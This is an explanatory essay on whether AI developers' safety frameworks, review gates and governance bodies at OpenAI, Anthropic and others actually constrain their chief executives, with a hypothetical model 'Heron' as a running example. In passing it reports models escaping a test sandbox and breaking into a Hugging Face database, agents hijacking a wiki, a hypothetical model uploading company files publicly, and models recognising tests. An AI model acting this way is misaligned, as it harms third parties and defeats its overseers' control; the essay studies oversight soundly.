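# Do AI developers' internal safety processes bind their own leaders?

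## What the processes are and what it would mean for them to bind

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies that build the most capable AI models have internal procedures to catch dangerous models before they do harm. Staff test new models for hazardous abilities, review them before release and record what goes wrong. The chief executive and the senior managers who make the final decisions on training and release (the leadership) usually also approve the rules for this work, appoint the staff who do it, and can change the rules or replace the staff. This raises the question of what happens when the leadership wants to go ahead but the procedures require it to stop.

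The rules are set out in a safety framework, a published policy that specifies which model capabilities trigger which tests, safeguards and decisions. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company piloted such a policy that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to adopt one, and four more joined them later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks published by December 2025. Nine include conditions for halting a release, eight include conditions for halting development, and all twelve provide for their own revision. The frameworks of Magic, Cohere and NVIDIA have no condition for halting a release, though Magic's and NVIDIA's do have one for halting development.

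### One model from training to release

Suppose an imaginary developer is about to train a model named Heron. The developer works much as OpenAI describes its own practice.

The staff know which abilities to look for before training starts. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sorts models into three tiers for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches Tier 2 if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, and Tier 3 if, for example, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI (2026) published the framework in May to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. Heron's developer has a similar list and has promised not to release a Tier 2 model without strong safeguards.

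Training takes place in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that should keep Heron away from outside systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, an overview from November 2026, describes this as the research stage, which comes before internal use and external release. The engineers who run the training are the first to see signs of trouble. During reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for doing tasks well, automatic monitors flag behaviour that departs from Heron's instructions, and the engineers watch whether the flags become more common. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes this kind of tracking, which is used in deciding whether to continue a training run.

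Heron may face its first release gate here. A release gate is a review that a model must pass before the developer trains it further, uses it internally or releases it. Gates in the middle of training are the least settled kind. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI said it was still building towards full "safety cases", the evidence-based arguments about risk that other safety-critical industries use.

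A separate team then runs safety evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do and inform decisions about training or releasing it. The team might ask Heron questions about planning laboratory work and compare its score with a level they chose in advance. The score is only a proxy: a low one can help rule out that Heron has reached Tier 2, but a high one does not establish that it has. At OpenAI, the finding also reflects "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Tests of behaviour are also less reliable because a model may recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI compared test cases with real use and found, somewhat to its researchers' surprise, that models with a strong tendency to reason about the test itself heeded warnings more often in real use. Somebody therefore has to interpret Heron's results, and a manager who wants an early launch can argue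 for an interpretation that allows it.

Next, employees start to use Heron in their own work, months before any customer does. Models can cause harm before they are released. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* recounts how, in July 2026, OpenAI models without their usual guardrails escaped an isolated test environment and broke into a database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. The public had no access to those versions, so a gate only before public release would have come too late. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model exposed failures that existing evaluations had missed, and that the company paused access while it built new evaluations.

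Say that in the second week an engineer notices that Heron has uploaded company files to a public website to finish a task. She files an incident report, which tells managers, a board or a regulator that something unsafe has happened or that someone has broken a rule. Under the system that OpenAI announced in September 2026, any employee may flag a case in which a model violated its instructions or safety limits. Senior safety and alignment leaders then decide whether to investigate further, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Investigators sort cases into three tracks, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. The company aims to publish the simplest cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve, and it has set no fixed timetable for complex ones. The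 developer reports Heron's upload to a regulator if it concludes that the law requires it to.

The last step is the review before public release. The reviewers have the test scores, a description of the safeguards and, if it has reached them, the engineer's report. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, a team of internal safety leaders, does this review. OpenAI says the group may recommend approving the deployment, further evaluation, or stronger protections. By this point the engineers have seen Heron's raw logs and the evaluators have seen its test scores, while the chief executive may have seen only a recommendation with a few pages of summary. The public gets a system card, a report on the model's tests and safeguards, when the model launches, so nobody outside the company has had a chance to object beforehand.

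### When a process binds

A process binds leaders if it stops them from doing something they still want to do. Suppose Heron's reviewers recommend waiting, but the chief executive, who has read and understood everything they have read, still wants to launch on Tuesday. If Heron doesn't launch then because the reviewers said to wait, the process has bound her.

Safety reviews often change a leader's mind without binding her. For example, she learns that Heron helped testers plan a dangerous experiment, and she no longer wants to launch. The reviewers have informed her and may have averted a disaster, but they have not overruled her. The same findings would have had no effect on a more stubborn leader, or on the same leader in a greater hurry.

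Delay is a harder case. OpenAI (2025), in an update on its voluntary commitments, wrote that its board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a release "until safety concerns are resolved". The strength of this power depends on who decides that the concerns are resolved. If the committee decides, leaders cannot launch without its consent, so the delay amounts to a veto. If the leaders decide, or if the delay expires, the launch is only postponed by some weeks.

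Sometimes the leader already wants to delay Heron when the safety reviewers meet, perhaps because it crashes too often or the lawyers are nervous. If the reviewers also say to wait, she has a respectable reason for doing what she would have done anyway.

Most of the time, informing and delaying leaders may well do more good than overruling them. A binding process can also wrongly keep a harmless model off the market. The case for binding rests on the occasions when leaders judge badly, for instance because a rival is about to launch and they have stopped listening.

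### Four ways to fail

Leaders who want to go ahead can get past a process in four ways:

- They skip it. Heron goes to every employee on Monday, and its review takes place on Thursday.
- They openly override it. The reviewers recommend waiting, and the chief executive replies in writing that the launch will go ahead.
- They reinterpret it so that it does not apply. Heron becomes "a minor update" to an older model, and minor updates need no review.
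- They rewrite it. The company raises the threshold for extra safeguards a month before Heron would have crossed it.

An open override is the easiest to detect, since it leaves a decision that contradicts a recommendation. It doesn't necessarily break a rule. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, leadership can approve or reject the advisory group's recommendations. Skipping the process leaves a gap in the files, which an auditor can find by checking them against a full list of models, if one exists.

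Reinterpretation is harder to identify, because people have to interpret words such as "incident" and "sufficient" in any case. A Reuters report carried by CNA, *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, describes a possible example, though it concerns disclosure rather than release. Reuters had reported that OpenAI officials knew that the company's agents had hijacked a dormant German wiki and chose not to make it public. OpenAI later said that the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. Outsiders cannot tell whether that was a fair reading of "security incident" or a convenient one.

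A company can rewrite its safety rules openly. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI, which had earlier said it would release no model above "medium risk", would now consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. But companies also revise their rules to tighten them, or because they have learned something. In August 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI was rewriting the same document, its Preparedness Framework, while applying tougher safeguards than before and keeping its largest planned training run on hold. A rewrite counts as a failure to bind only if it allows something that the leaders wanted and the old text would have stopped. Knowing when the rules changed helps show whether this happened, and OpenAI has undertaken to publish material changes to its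 *Frontier Governance Framework*, with its reasons, within 30 days.

A company that reinterprets or rewrites its rules can still say truthfully that it followed every rule it had, which is one reason to be careful with compliance records.

### Why a good compliance record proves little

A hypothetical developer has held 40 reviews. In 36 of them, the reviewers said to go ahead, and the leader, who wanted to, did. In the other four, they said to wait. The leader also wanted to wait in three of those, but in the fourth she wanted to release the model and did so.

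The company followed its reviewers in 39 of 40 cases. In the remaining case, the only one in which the reviewers and the leader disagreed, the leader prevailed. The 39 cases do not show whether the process binds the leader, because they would have come out the same way if the reviewers had had no power.

If the reviewers had won that single conflict, compliance would have risen by only 2.5 percentage points, to 40 out of 40. That win would still be weak evidence that the process binds the leader, because a leader who settled every conflict by coin toss would side with the reviewers in a single conflict half the time.

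Compliance rates can even rank two companies in the wrong order. Suppose a second developer's reviewers said "go" 20 times and "wait" 20 times. Its leader wanted to go ahead every time they said "wait", but gave way in ten of those cases. The company followed its reviewers in only 30 of 40 cases, a lower rate than the first developer's. Yet its process overrode the leader ten times, while the first developer's process never did.

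Applying the test requires knowing what the leader wanted after she had seen the evidence and before she had to act on the verdict. A review file may not record that, and memory is a poor substitute because a leader who gave way may prefer to recall that she had agreed all along.

There is worse, because some conflicts never reach the file. Reviewers who expect a "wait" to be futile may soften it to "go, with extra monitoring". Leaders who expect a "wait" may drop a plan before anyone reviews it. Suppose that five of the first developer's 36 "go" verdicts were softened ones, on models that the reviewers privately thought should wait. Or suppose that its leader had wanted to release six further models and shelved them because she expected a refusal. The files look identical throughout:

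| What happened out of sight | Compliance on file | Real conflicts | Conflicts the process won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39 of 40 | 1 | 0 |
| Reviewers softened five verdicts | 39 of 40 | 6 | 0 |
| The leader dropped six plans | 39 of 40 | 7 | 6 |
| Both | 39 of 40 | 12 | 6 |

A safety process can look stronger than it is when reviewers soften their verdicts, and weaker than it is when leaders drop plans because they expect a refusal. A process that never seems to stop anything might therefore be ineffective, or so strict that nobody tries to get a risky plan through it. The second possibility is worth taking seriously, but it is also very convenient for a company, which can cite abandoned plans that no outsider can count. Firms abandon models for many reasons, including cost and poor performance, so crediting the safety process requires evidence such as a dated message in which the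 leader gives the expected refusal as her reason. Similarly, an early draft that is harsher than the final version would be evidence of a softened verdict.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Written rules show who has final authority on paper and whether a leader who overrides the reviewers breaks any rule, but not what happens when someone invokes those rules. Theory and experiments can identify the conditions under which people keep to limits they set for themselves, though not whether a given company meets those conditions. Studies of other firms give some idea of how often managers adopt a control and then work around it, to the extent that those firms resemble AI developers.

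Court records are among the few places where messages or sworn answers may reveal what a leader wanted before a decision, but their contents do not all carry equal weight. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the state's attorney general alleged 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth before safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Sworn testimony carries more weight than such allegations, but it is still one person's account, and a court's finding carries more weight than either.

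Staff warnings can reveal skipped reviews and softened findings that official records tend to miss, although a staff member may see only part of a decision. Public release decisions show what the company did and when, but usually not what its leaders would have preferred. Where a leader also makes the technical judgement on whether a model is fit to proceed, even good records may show no conflict, because the same person would have to both want the launch and object to it.

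Laws can set prohibitions that leaders can't rewrite, provided somebody enforces them. Outside assessors can examine the evidence behind a company's safety verdicts. ITPro reports that OpenAI has agreed to give four organisations, including METR, access that may include unfinished versions of models, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers. With that access, an assessor could compare the test results with what the reviewers wrote and catch a softened verdict, but might still be unable to stop the release.

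## What the written rules say about who decides

If her company used OpenAI's framework, a chief executive could launch Heron against her reviewers' advice without breaking any rule. Anthropic's policy gives more power to people outside management, but Anthropic has revised it seven times since 2023 and dropped its promise to pause when safeguards fall short.

### OpenAI's chain of decision

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, the staff who test a model first run automated evaluations, compile the results in a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). The SAG decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or whether to seek more evidence, such as a study by outside experts. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report, which covers how the model could cause severe harm, how well the safeguards work and how much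 risk remains. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The SAG then makes its recommendation. If it wants further work, OpenAI asks it to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

The recommendation goes to leadership, which the framework defines as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. Leadership makes the final decision on whether to launch and accepts any remaining risk. The SAG has no power to "filibuster", so if it withheld its opinion on Heron to delay the launch, the chief executive could decide without it. Leadership also appoints the SAG's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms, so a member who recommends waiting in March may need the same leaders to reappoint her in June.

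The SAG does make the final decision when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. This should make it harder for a leader to avoid review by calling Heron a minor update, although leadership chose the chair, who settles any disagreement within the group.

The board sits above leadership and, on paper, can overrule the chief executive. It can reverse a decision or order a different course "where necessary", and its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review decisions and demand reports. But under the appendix that sets out these roles, leaders do not have to tell the committee about an override before they act on it, and the SAG has no right to appeal to the board. Suppose Heron launches on Tuesday and the committee learns of the override on Thursday. The board can order the company to withdraw the model, but it will already have been available to anyone for two days. The committee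 can use its power to delay a release, which OpenAI's agreements with state attorneys general also concern, only if it learns of the override before the launch.

OpenAI promises to document the SAG's decision and reasoning. Any employee may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, except where the information is highly sensitive. For major launches, OpenAI publishes its reasons for deploying, with redactions where it thinks necessary. It does not explicitly promise to tell the public when leaders reject a recommendation. An employee could spot an override by comparing the summary with the launch, but the public might see only the reasons for going ahead.

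### How OpenAI's rules have changed

OpenAI created the SAG in a "beta" version of the framework in 2023. That version made a Preparedness team responsible for monitoring and forecasting risks and reporting regularly to the SAG. The team also managed safety drills and helped arrange third-party audits.

In the 2025 revision, OpenAI removed the "low" and "medium" risk levels, which it said had played no operational part, and kept "High" and "Critical". A model with High capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with Critical capability needs them even during development. OpenAI also replaced its promise to release nothing above "medium" with a test of whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The SAG assesses whether they do, but leadership can reach a different conclusion. Safety drills became a lower priority, in favour of continuous attempts by OpenAI to break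 its own safeguards. The appendix on roles now lists duties for the SAG, leadership and the board, but none for a Preparedness team.

The same revision deals with reckless rivals. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires of itself in that area. It must first confirm "rigorously" that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

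- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

The clause still requires OpenAI to keep some safeguards, so it does not let the company release whatever a rival has released. The argument for the clause is that a rival's release has already raised the danger to everybody, so OpenAI's caution prevents less harm than before.

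The clause's weakness is that small reductions can add up. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 out of 10 and a rival releases a similar model at 4. OpenAI could drop to 5 and still be more protective than the rival. If the rival then fell to 3, OpenAI could drop to 4. Each step might add little to the overall risk, given what the rival had already done, but after two steps OpenAI's rating would have halved. OpenAI itself judges whether each step meets the conditions. The clause's one advantage over an ordinary override is that OpenAI has to announce that it is using it.

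For Critical models, the 2025 text requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI writes that standard, and its leadership has the final decision on it, so the people the halt is meant to restrain can also end it. However, a separate clause requires that the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk while development continues.

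OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical threshold. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was still rewriting it on 18 August, when it also said that a model called Astra might have reached that threshold for cybersecurity. A significant amount of Astra research was on hold until it could meet a tougher security standard. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model under the existing framework. Applying an inconvenient threshold to its own model counts in OpenAI's favour. Still, Astra seems to have reached the threshold before OpenAI finished the rules it had expected to write first, and the company does not appear to have published the new version by the end of November.

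OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the newer of its two sets of rules, has a lower threshold for catastrophe: more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It refers readers to the appendix of the 2025 framework for who decides on a launch, so the chain of decision is the same.

The two documents have different amendment procedures. The SAG, several department heads or executive leadership may propose changes to the newer one. The legal department manages the process, and material changes go to the SSC "for oversight", which is weaker than "for approval". The SAG reviews proposed changes to the *Preparedness Framework* and makes a recommendation, and leadership decides, as it does with launches. A chief executive who did not want to publicly overrule the SAG on Heron could therefore propose a higher threshold instead. The SAG might object to that too, but she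 would again have the final decision unless the board stepped in.

OpenAI's overview of November 2026 now requires a model to pass one safety review to move from research to internal use and another to move from there to release. But the overview is vaguer about the SAG's role. OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG, whereas the 2025 text has the SAG review every deployment that the framework covers. The looser wording could have an innocent explanation, since more decisions now need a review and one group may not be able to handle them all. Still, it leaves open who reviews a model during training, and whether that person could hold the model back.

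### Anthropic's officer, board and Trust

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to having a Responsible Scaling Officer, who helps put the policy into effect, and to giving staff a way to report breaches anonymously. In February 2026, Anthropic expanded its reporting channels and let employees make informal inquiries about possible violations, according to the policy's online version history (Anthropic, 2026).

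Anthropic differs more from OpenAI in who oversees management. It has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members hold no equity and are independent of management and investors, according to Anthropic (2026). The Trust advises leadership on major decisions about AI risk, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. It can also elect and remove the directors who fill a majority of the board's authorised seats. It cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, according to the company's share prospectus, cited in NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* Anthropic's seven co-founders have 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors.

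If Heron belonged to Anthropic and the trustees wanted to stop it, they would have to persuade the directors or replace enough of them, and the directors would then have to confront the chief executive. This could give the trustees great influence in a dispute that lasts for months, but much less over a launch only days away.

The Trust might not use its power. In *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an online discussion of the policy's first version, one commenter argued that the board could lawfully dismiss the chief executive even at great cost to shareholders. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which may weigh the public interest against profit. But the commenter took remarks attributed to the company's general counsel as a sign that the Trust would not be a meaningful check in practice. This is one outsider's guess, and Anthropic has since given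 the Trust more responsibilities.

In February 2026 Anthropic introduced Risk Reports, which assess the risks of its models and explain why it is continuing to develop and deploy them. Since April the Trust has been able to request an outside review of a report and approve the choice of reviewers, and Anthropic must brief it regularly.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research organisation, describes a further safeguard. The reports distinguish overall risk from marginal risk, the amount that Anthropic adds to the danger its rivals already create. If a decision to go ahead rests partly on a claim that the marginal risk is low, the board and the Trust must approve it. OpenAI's clause on rivals uses a similar argument but does not require such approval. Anthropic's rule comes closest of those discussed so far to binding the chief executive before she acts, because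 she needs the consent of people she did not appoint. However, a leader who maintained that Heron's overall risk was acceptable would not need the marginal-risk argument, and so would not need their approval.

The table compares the two companies' rules on the main points.

| | OpenAI, 2025 framework | Anthropic, with changes up to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the tests? | Staff, with outside testers in some cases | Staff |
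| Who reviews or recommends? | The SAG | A Responsible Scaling Officer (2025 version); outside reviewers if the Trust asks for them |
| Who decides? | The chief executive or a delegate | The company, with the approval of the board and the Trust if the case rests partly on marginal risk |
| Who can reverse the decision? | The board | The Trust can replace most of the board, but not the chief executive |
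| How do the rules change? | The SAG recommends and leadership decides | The company logs every change publicly |
| Must the company publish an override? | No explicit duty | Risk Reports explain decisions to continue |

### Anthropic's rewrites

Anthropic reviewed its own compliance with the policy after a year and published the findings in October 2024. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late and replaced some placeholder tests without updating the policy. It had also left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and its tests in one area were not designed to establish a safety margin that the policy mentioned. Anthropic judged that all these lapses posed minimal risk.

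Few companies publish a list like this, and the lapses were minor. Anthropic responded by extending the interval between evaluations from three months to six, saying that this would avoid rushed work, and concluded that its policies needed more flexibility. It may well have been right about the rushed work, but doubling the time allowed after missing a deadline solves a company's compliance problem whether or not it makes the company any safer.

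The next contested change came on 14 May 2025, shortly before Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4. It concerned the security standard for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of stronger protections that the policy requires for more dangerous models. The standard had already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable people with inside access who work for a government. Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude any insider who was either sophisticated or state-compromised. The standard therefore no longer required protection against a skilled employee who wanted to steal a model for his own purposes.

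Anthropic called this a minor revision. The timing looks bad, but it does not prove that the change let the company do something the old text would have stopped. That would be true only if Anthropic's defences against insiders fell short of the old standard on the day Opus 4 launched. The version history does not show whether they did, but an internal security assessment from early May could.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, made a much larger change by dropping the commitment to pause if safeguards were inadequate. It also introduced the Risk Reports and a published roadmap of safety goals. The 2023 policy had implied that Anthropic would temporarily stop training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. The 2025 version was already more flexible, as Anthropic committed to using interim measures to reduce the risk to acceptable levels if a model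 needed ASL-3 protections that were not ready.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which announced the rewrite, described the policy as a living document that the company would change as it learned how the rules worked in practice. A promise to stop at a threshold is difficult to keep when the developer is unsure whether a model has crossed it. Two weeks before the announcement, Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

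Another argument for the change is based on marginal risk. If several rivals are building equally dangerous models, a company that pauses alone removes only its own contribution to the danger and may lose influence over how the others behave. But every company in the race can make this argument at the same time.

Critics replied that Anthropic had given up the most important part of the policy. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger Zvi, recounts a public exchange between Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Calvin said that version 3.0 drops unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company cannot give enough assurance about risk. He also said that Anthropic was the first company to write a second, weaker framework alongside its main policy, and that the second framework has no binding provisions on internal use.

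Amodei answered by listing sacrifices the company had made, including delaying its Mythos model, filtering biological content aggressively and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Zvi agreed that the sacrifices were substantial, though he thought other considerations had forced Anthropic to make several of them. Even if Anthropic deserves credit for every item, the list does not answer Calvin's objection about commitments, because it shows what Anthropic's leaders chose to do, and Calvin was asking what they would have to do if they preferred not to.

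Anthropic's next revision, in April 2026, clarified that the company remains free to pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, even if the policy does not require it. Anthropic has since used that freedom. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*, Amodei announced in a blog post on 30 November that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future ones. In the same post, he recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. These measures may reduce risk, and they were presumably expensive. But a freedom to pause only helps when the leaders want to pause, and Anthropic chose the length of the wait itself.

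Anthropic has also adjusted its thresholds since the rewrite. The policy referred to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". In April Anthropic specified that this meant doubling the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities, rather than doubling researchers' productivity. This threshold is probably harder for a model to meet, because doubling researchers' productivity need not double progress. Anthropic said the clarification did not significantly change the policy's substance. In May it revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons to track the threat more closely.

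Outsiders can at least see these changes. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies of most revisions, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on how the policy has changed since the previous report. Readers can find out when a threshold changed and compare the date with the launches that followed.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other frameworks differ in how firmly they commit their companies to stopping. In METR's December 2025 comparison, Google DeepMind and Meta had conditions for halting both release and development, while xAI had them only for release. Meta wrote that if a model reached its critical risk threshold and nobody could mitigate the danger, "we will stop development". xAI described thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". Google DeepMind defined critical capability levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes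 countermeasures.

Even Meta's sentence, the firmest of these, leaves open who decides that the model has reached the threshold and that the danger cannot be mitigated. If the person who wants the launch decides both, "we will stop" does little to constrain her, because she will stop only if she agrees that she should.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve frameworks and reported that it is not clear who makes the final decision or has a veto. Most of the companies also used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps like pausing development.

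### Scoring the frameworks

The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, drew up 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They scored each company on every criterion, 780 scores in all, and included their reasons and quotations from the company's framework. The criteria cover four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance, which includes decision-making, audit and board oversight.

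Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54%. The scores measure how much of a demanding ideal each company has put in writing, not how well its process works. Stelling and colleagues note that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The scores predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite.

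Governance had the widest gap between ordinary and best practice. The median company scored 20%, while a combination of the best rules would have reached 75%. Companies can write down who has a veto without a scientific breakthrough, as other industries have done for decades. In risk analysis, combining the best practices would still have produced only 39%, perhaps because some of the necessary methods do not exist yet.

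The scores for individual safeguards are lower still. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. Anthropic scored 75%, and G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning a related role without describing it in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Risk officers and internal auditors matter because, in other dangerous industries, they help keep commercial pressure from overriding safety.

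Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification. They warn that companies that measure risk against their competitors can all lower their standards together, a problem that OpenAI's clause on rivals illustrates.

The study acknowledges that written commitments may not reflect practice, that it checked whether commitments were present and not how good they were, and that scoring involves subjective judgement. A higher score also doesn't necessarily mean that leaders are more tightly bound. Suppose Heron's developer adds an audit team, a risk register and a risk officer to its framework. The additions may well be useful, and its weighted total could rise a long way. But if the clause that settles conflicts still lets the chief executive decide alone, she can launch over the objections of the audit team and the risk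 officer.

The score could also understate how constrained a company's leaders are. A company with a thin framework might have a stubborn head of safety whom no chief executive would dare to overrule, but her influence would not raise the score. That influence might disappear when she resigned, whereas written rules can outlast the people who hold the jobs.

### The teams that supply the evidence

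The SAG relies largely on staff reports. Leaders can therefore weaken a review without changing the framework, by breaking up or understaffing the teams that write those reports. They can also strengthen it, for example by putting safety specialists closer to the engineers who build the models. Outsiders often find it hard to tell which has happened.

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July 2026, weeks after the company's models attacked Hugging Face. According to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026), which relayed the report, the team had assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Senior staff in existing teams took over its work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. Nobody appeared to have lost a job, and OpenAI described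 the change as streamlining ahead of its stock market listing.

"We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson said, adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when Constantin updated her article on 18 August. In the article, she also acknowledged that her publication should have asked OpenAI for comment first.

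Both accounts fit the same organisation chart. Nobody disputes that senior staff within existing teams are responsible for the separate risks, only whether what remains should be called a team. Whether anyone still combines the findings matters more. In 2023 the Preparedness team was explicitly responsible for compiling the evidence into regular reports for the SAG. Constantin concluded that no single team now has the whole picture, while OpenAI's reply suggests that the head of safety does.

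Suppose Heron is slightly better than expected at both planning laboratory work and breaking into computers. The biology lead and the cyber lead might each report, correctly, that it remains below the threshold in their own field. Somebody has to notice that a model with both abilities could break into a laboratory's systems and help someone misuse what it finds there. Under the 2025 framework, the SAG could ask for a deeper study of this if the reports gave it a reason to. Leadership is responsible for providing resources for the work behind those reports, and the appendix on roles does not require leadership to consult the SAG or the board before reorganising the staff who do it.

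## Theory and experiments on rules that decision-makers set for themselves

A chief executive who makes the final decision on launching Heron, and on changing the rules for launches, is in some ways like a king who can repeal his own laws. Political philosophers have long asked whether such a king is subject to his laws at all. One argument that he is not carries over easily to AI companies:

1. A rule does not bind anyone who can release himself from it whenever he likes.
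2. The leaders of AI companies can amend or waive their own safety rules.
3. Therefore, those rules do not bind them.

The first premise comes from chapter 26 of *Leviathan* (1651), where Hobbes argued that a sovereign is not subject to the civil laws because he can repeal any law that troubles him. Hobbes concluded that the sovereign was free even before he repealed it. He reasoned that whoever can bind can also release, so someone who is bound only to himself is not bound. On this view, a rule does not bind Heron's chief executive if she could waive it, even if she never does.

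The second premise is more true of some companies than of others. OpenAI's leadership decides on changes to its *Preparedness Framework*, although the board can step in. Anthropic's chief executive needs the consent of the board and the Trust when a decision rests partly on marginal risk. Hobbes's argument applies less well to that rule, because the chief executive cannot release himself from it alone.

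### Who holds the ropes

Writers on self-imposed rules often compare them to the ropes that held Ulysses. He wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, so he told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore him if he begged to be released. When he begged, they tied him tighter.

In *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay adapted from a lecture, Pelc (2026) asks how the crew know which Ulysses to trust. In Homer's story they have good reason to trust the earlier one, because the wax in their ears keeps the song from tempting them and they would die with him if they obeyed his later order. Heron's reviewers are in a weaker position, because the chief executive can replace them and, if they own shares, an early launch may tempt them too. Her later order may also be wiser than her earlier one, if she has since learned that Heron is safe.

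In 1979, the political theorist Jon Elster helped popularize the comparison with Ulysses tied to the mast, but he later doubted how well it suited constitutions. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he pointed out that people who write constitutions are often trying to bind others, such as their opponents or successors. He also noted that a society has nobody outside itself to hold it to its own rules.

A safety framework can likewise serve to bind others. A chief executive may sincerely welcome one because it restrains her impatient product managers while leaving the final decision to her. Elster's other doubt is less damaging here, since courts, customers and regulators could hold a company to its framework if they chose to.

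*Ulysses Rebound*, a thesis on this debate, replies that both objections rest on a confused idea of commitment. It argues that people often don't control whether they are committed. For example, if researchers joined Heron's developer because of its framework, the chief executive may owe them something that she cannot cancel by editing the document. That seems right about obligation, but the obligation won't stop Heron from launching on Tuesday if nobody can make her honour it.

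Spinoza, whom Elster quotes, thought that laws could bind even a king, and gave the example of the Persian kings in the Book of Daniel. King Darius signs a decree and then discovers that it condemns Daniel. He tries until sunset to save him, but his officials remind him that royal decrees cannot be changed, and he gives in. The decree fully binds Darius, since he still wants to break it and does not. It is also a terrible decree, which the officials designed to trap Daniel.

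The officials had as much to do with this as the decree did. *Parchment and Politics*, a *Harvard Law Review* article, raises the same question about modern constitutions: what takes the place of Ulysses's ropes when a popular president respects limits that conflict with his immediate interests? A constitution's text cannot physically restrain him, so the explanation has to include what other people would do if he ignored it.

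### When breaking a rule costs enough

The main reply to Hobbes is that a rule can bind decision-makers who are able to break it, as long as breaking it would leave them worse off than keeping it.

This reply fails under a strict definition of commitment. According to Verbeek (2007), Elster holds that a person commits herself only if she acts now in order to have fewer options later than she would otherwise have. Heron's chief executive can still launch after signing her framework, so she has not committed herself in this sense.

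Elster also described looser methods. In *Ulysses Revisited*, the first part of his book, he wrote that people bind themselves by removing options, attaching penalties to them, delaying access to them, and keeping themselves from knowing about them. A company could remove its option of launching alone by giving an outside body one of two keys needed to release a model. It could also delay any change to its rules by 90 days, so that a leader who wanted to launch next week would gain nothing by rewriting them. OpenAI's promise to publish material changes to its *Frontier Governance Framework* within 30 days makes a rewrite more embarrassing but does not delay it.

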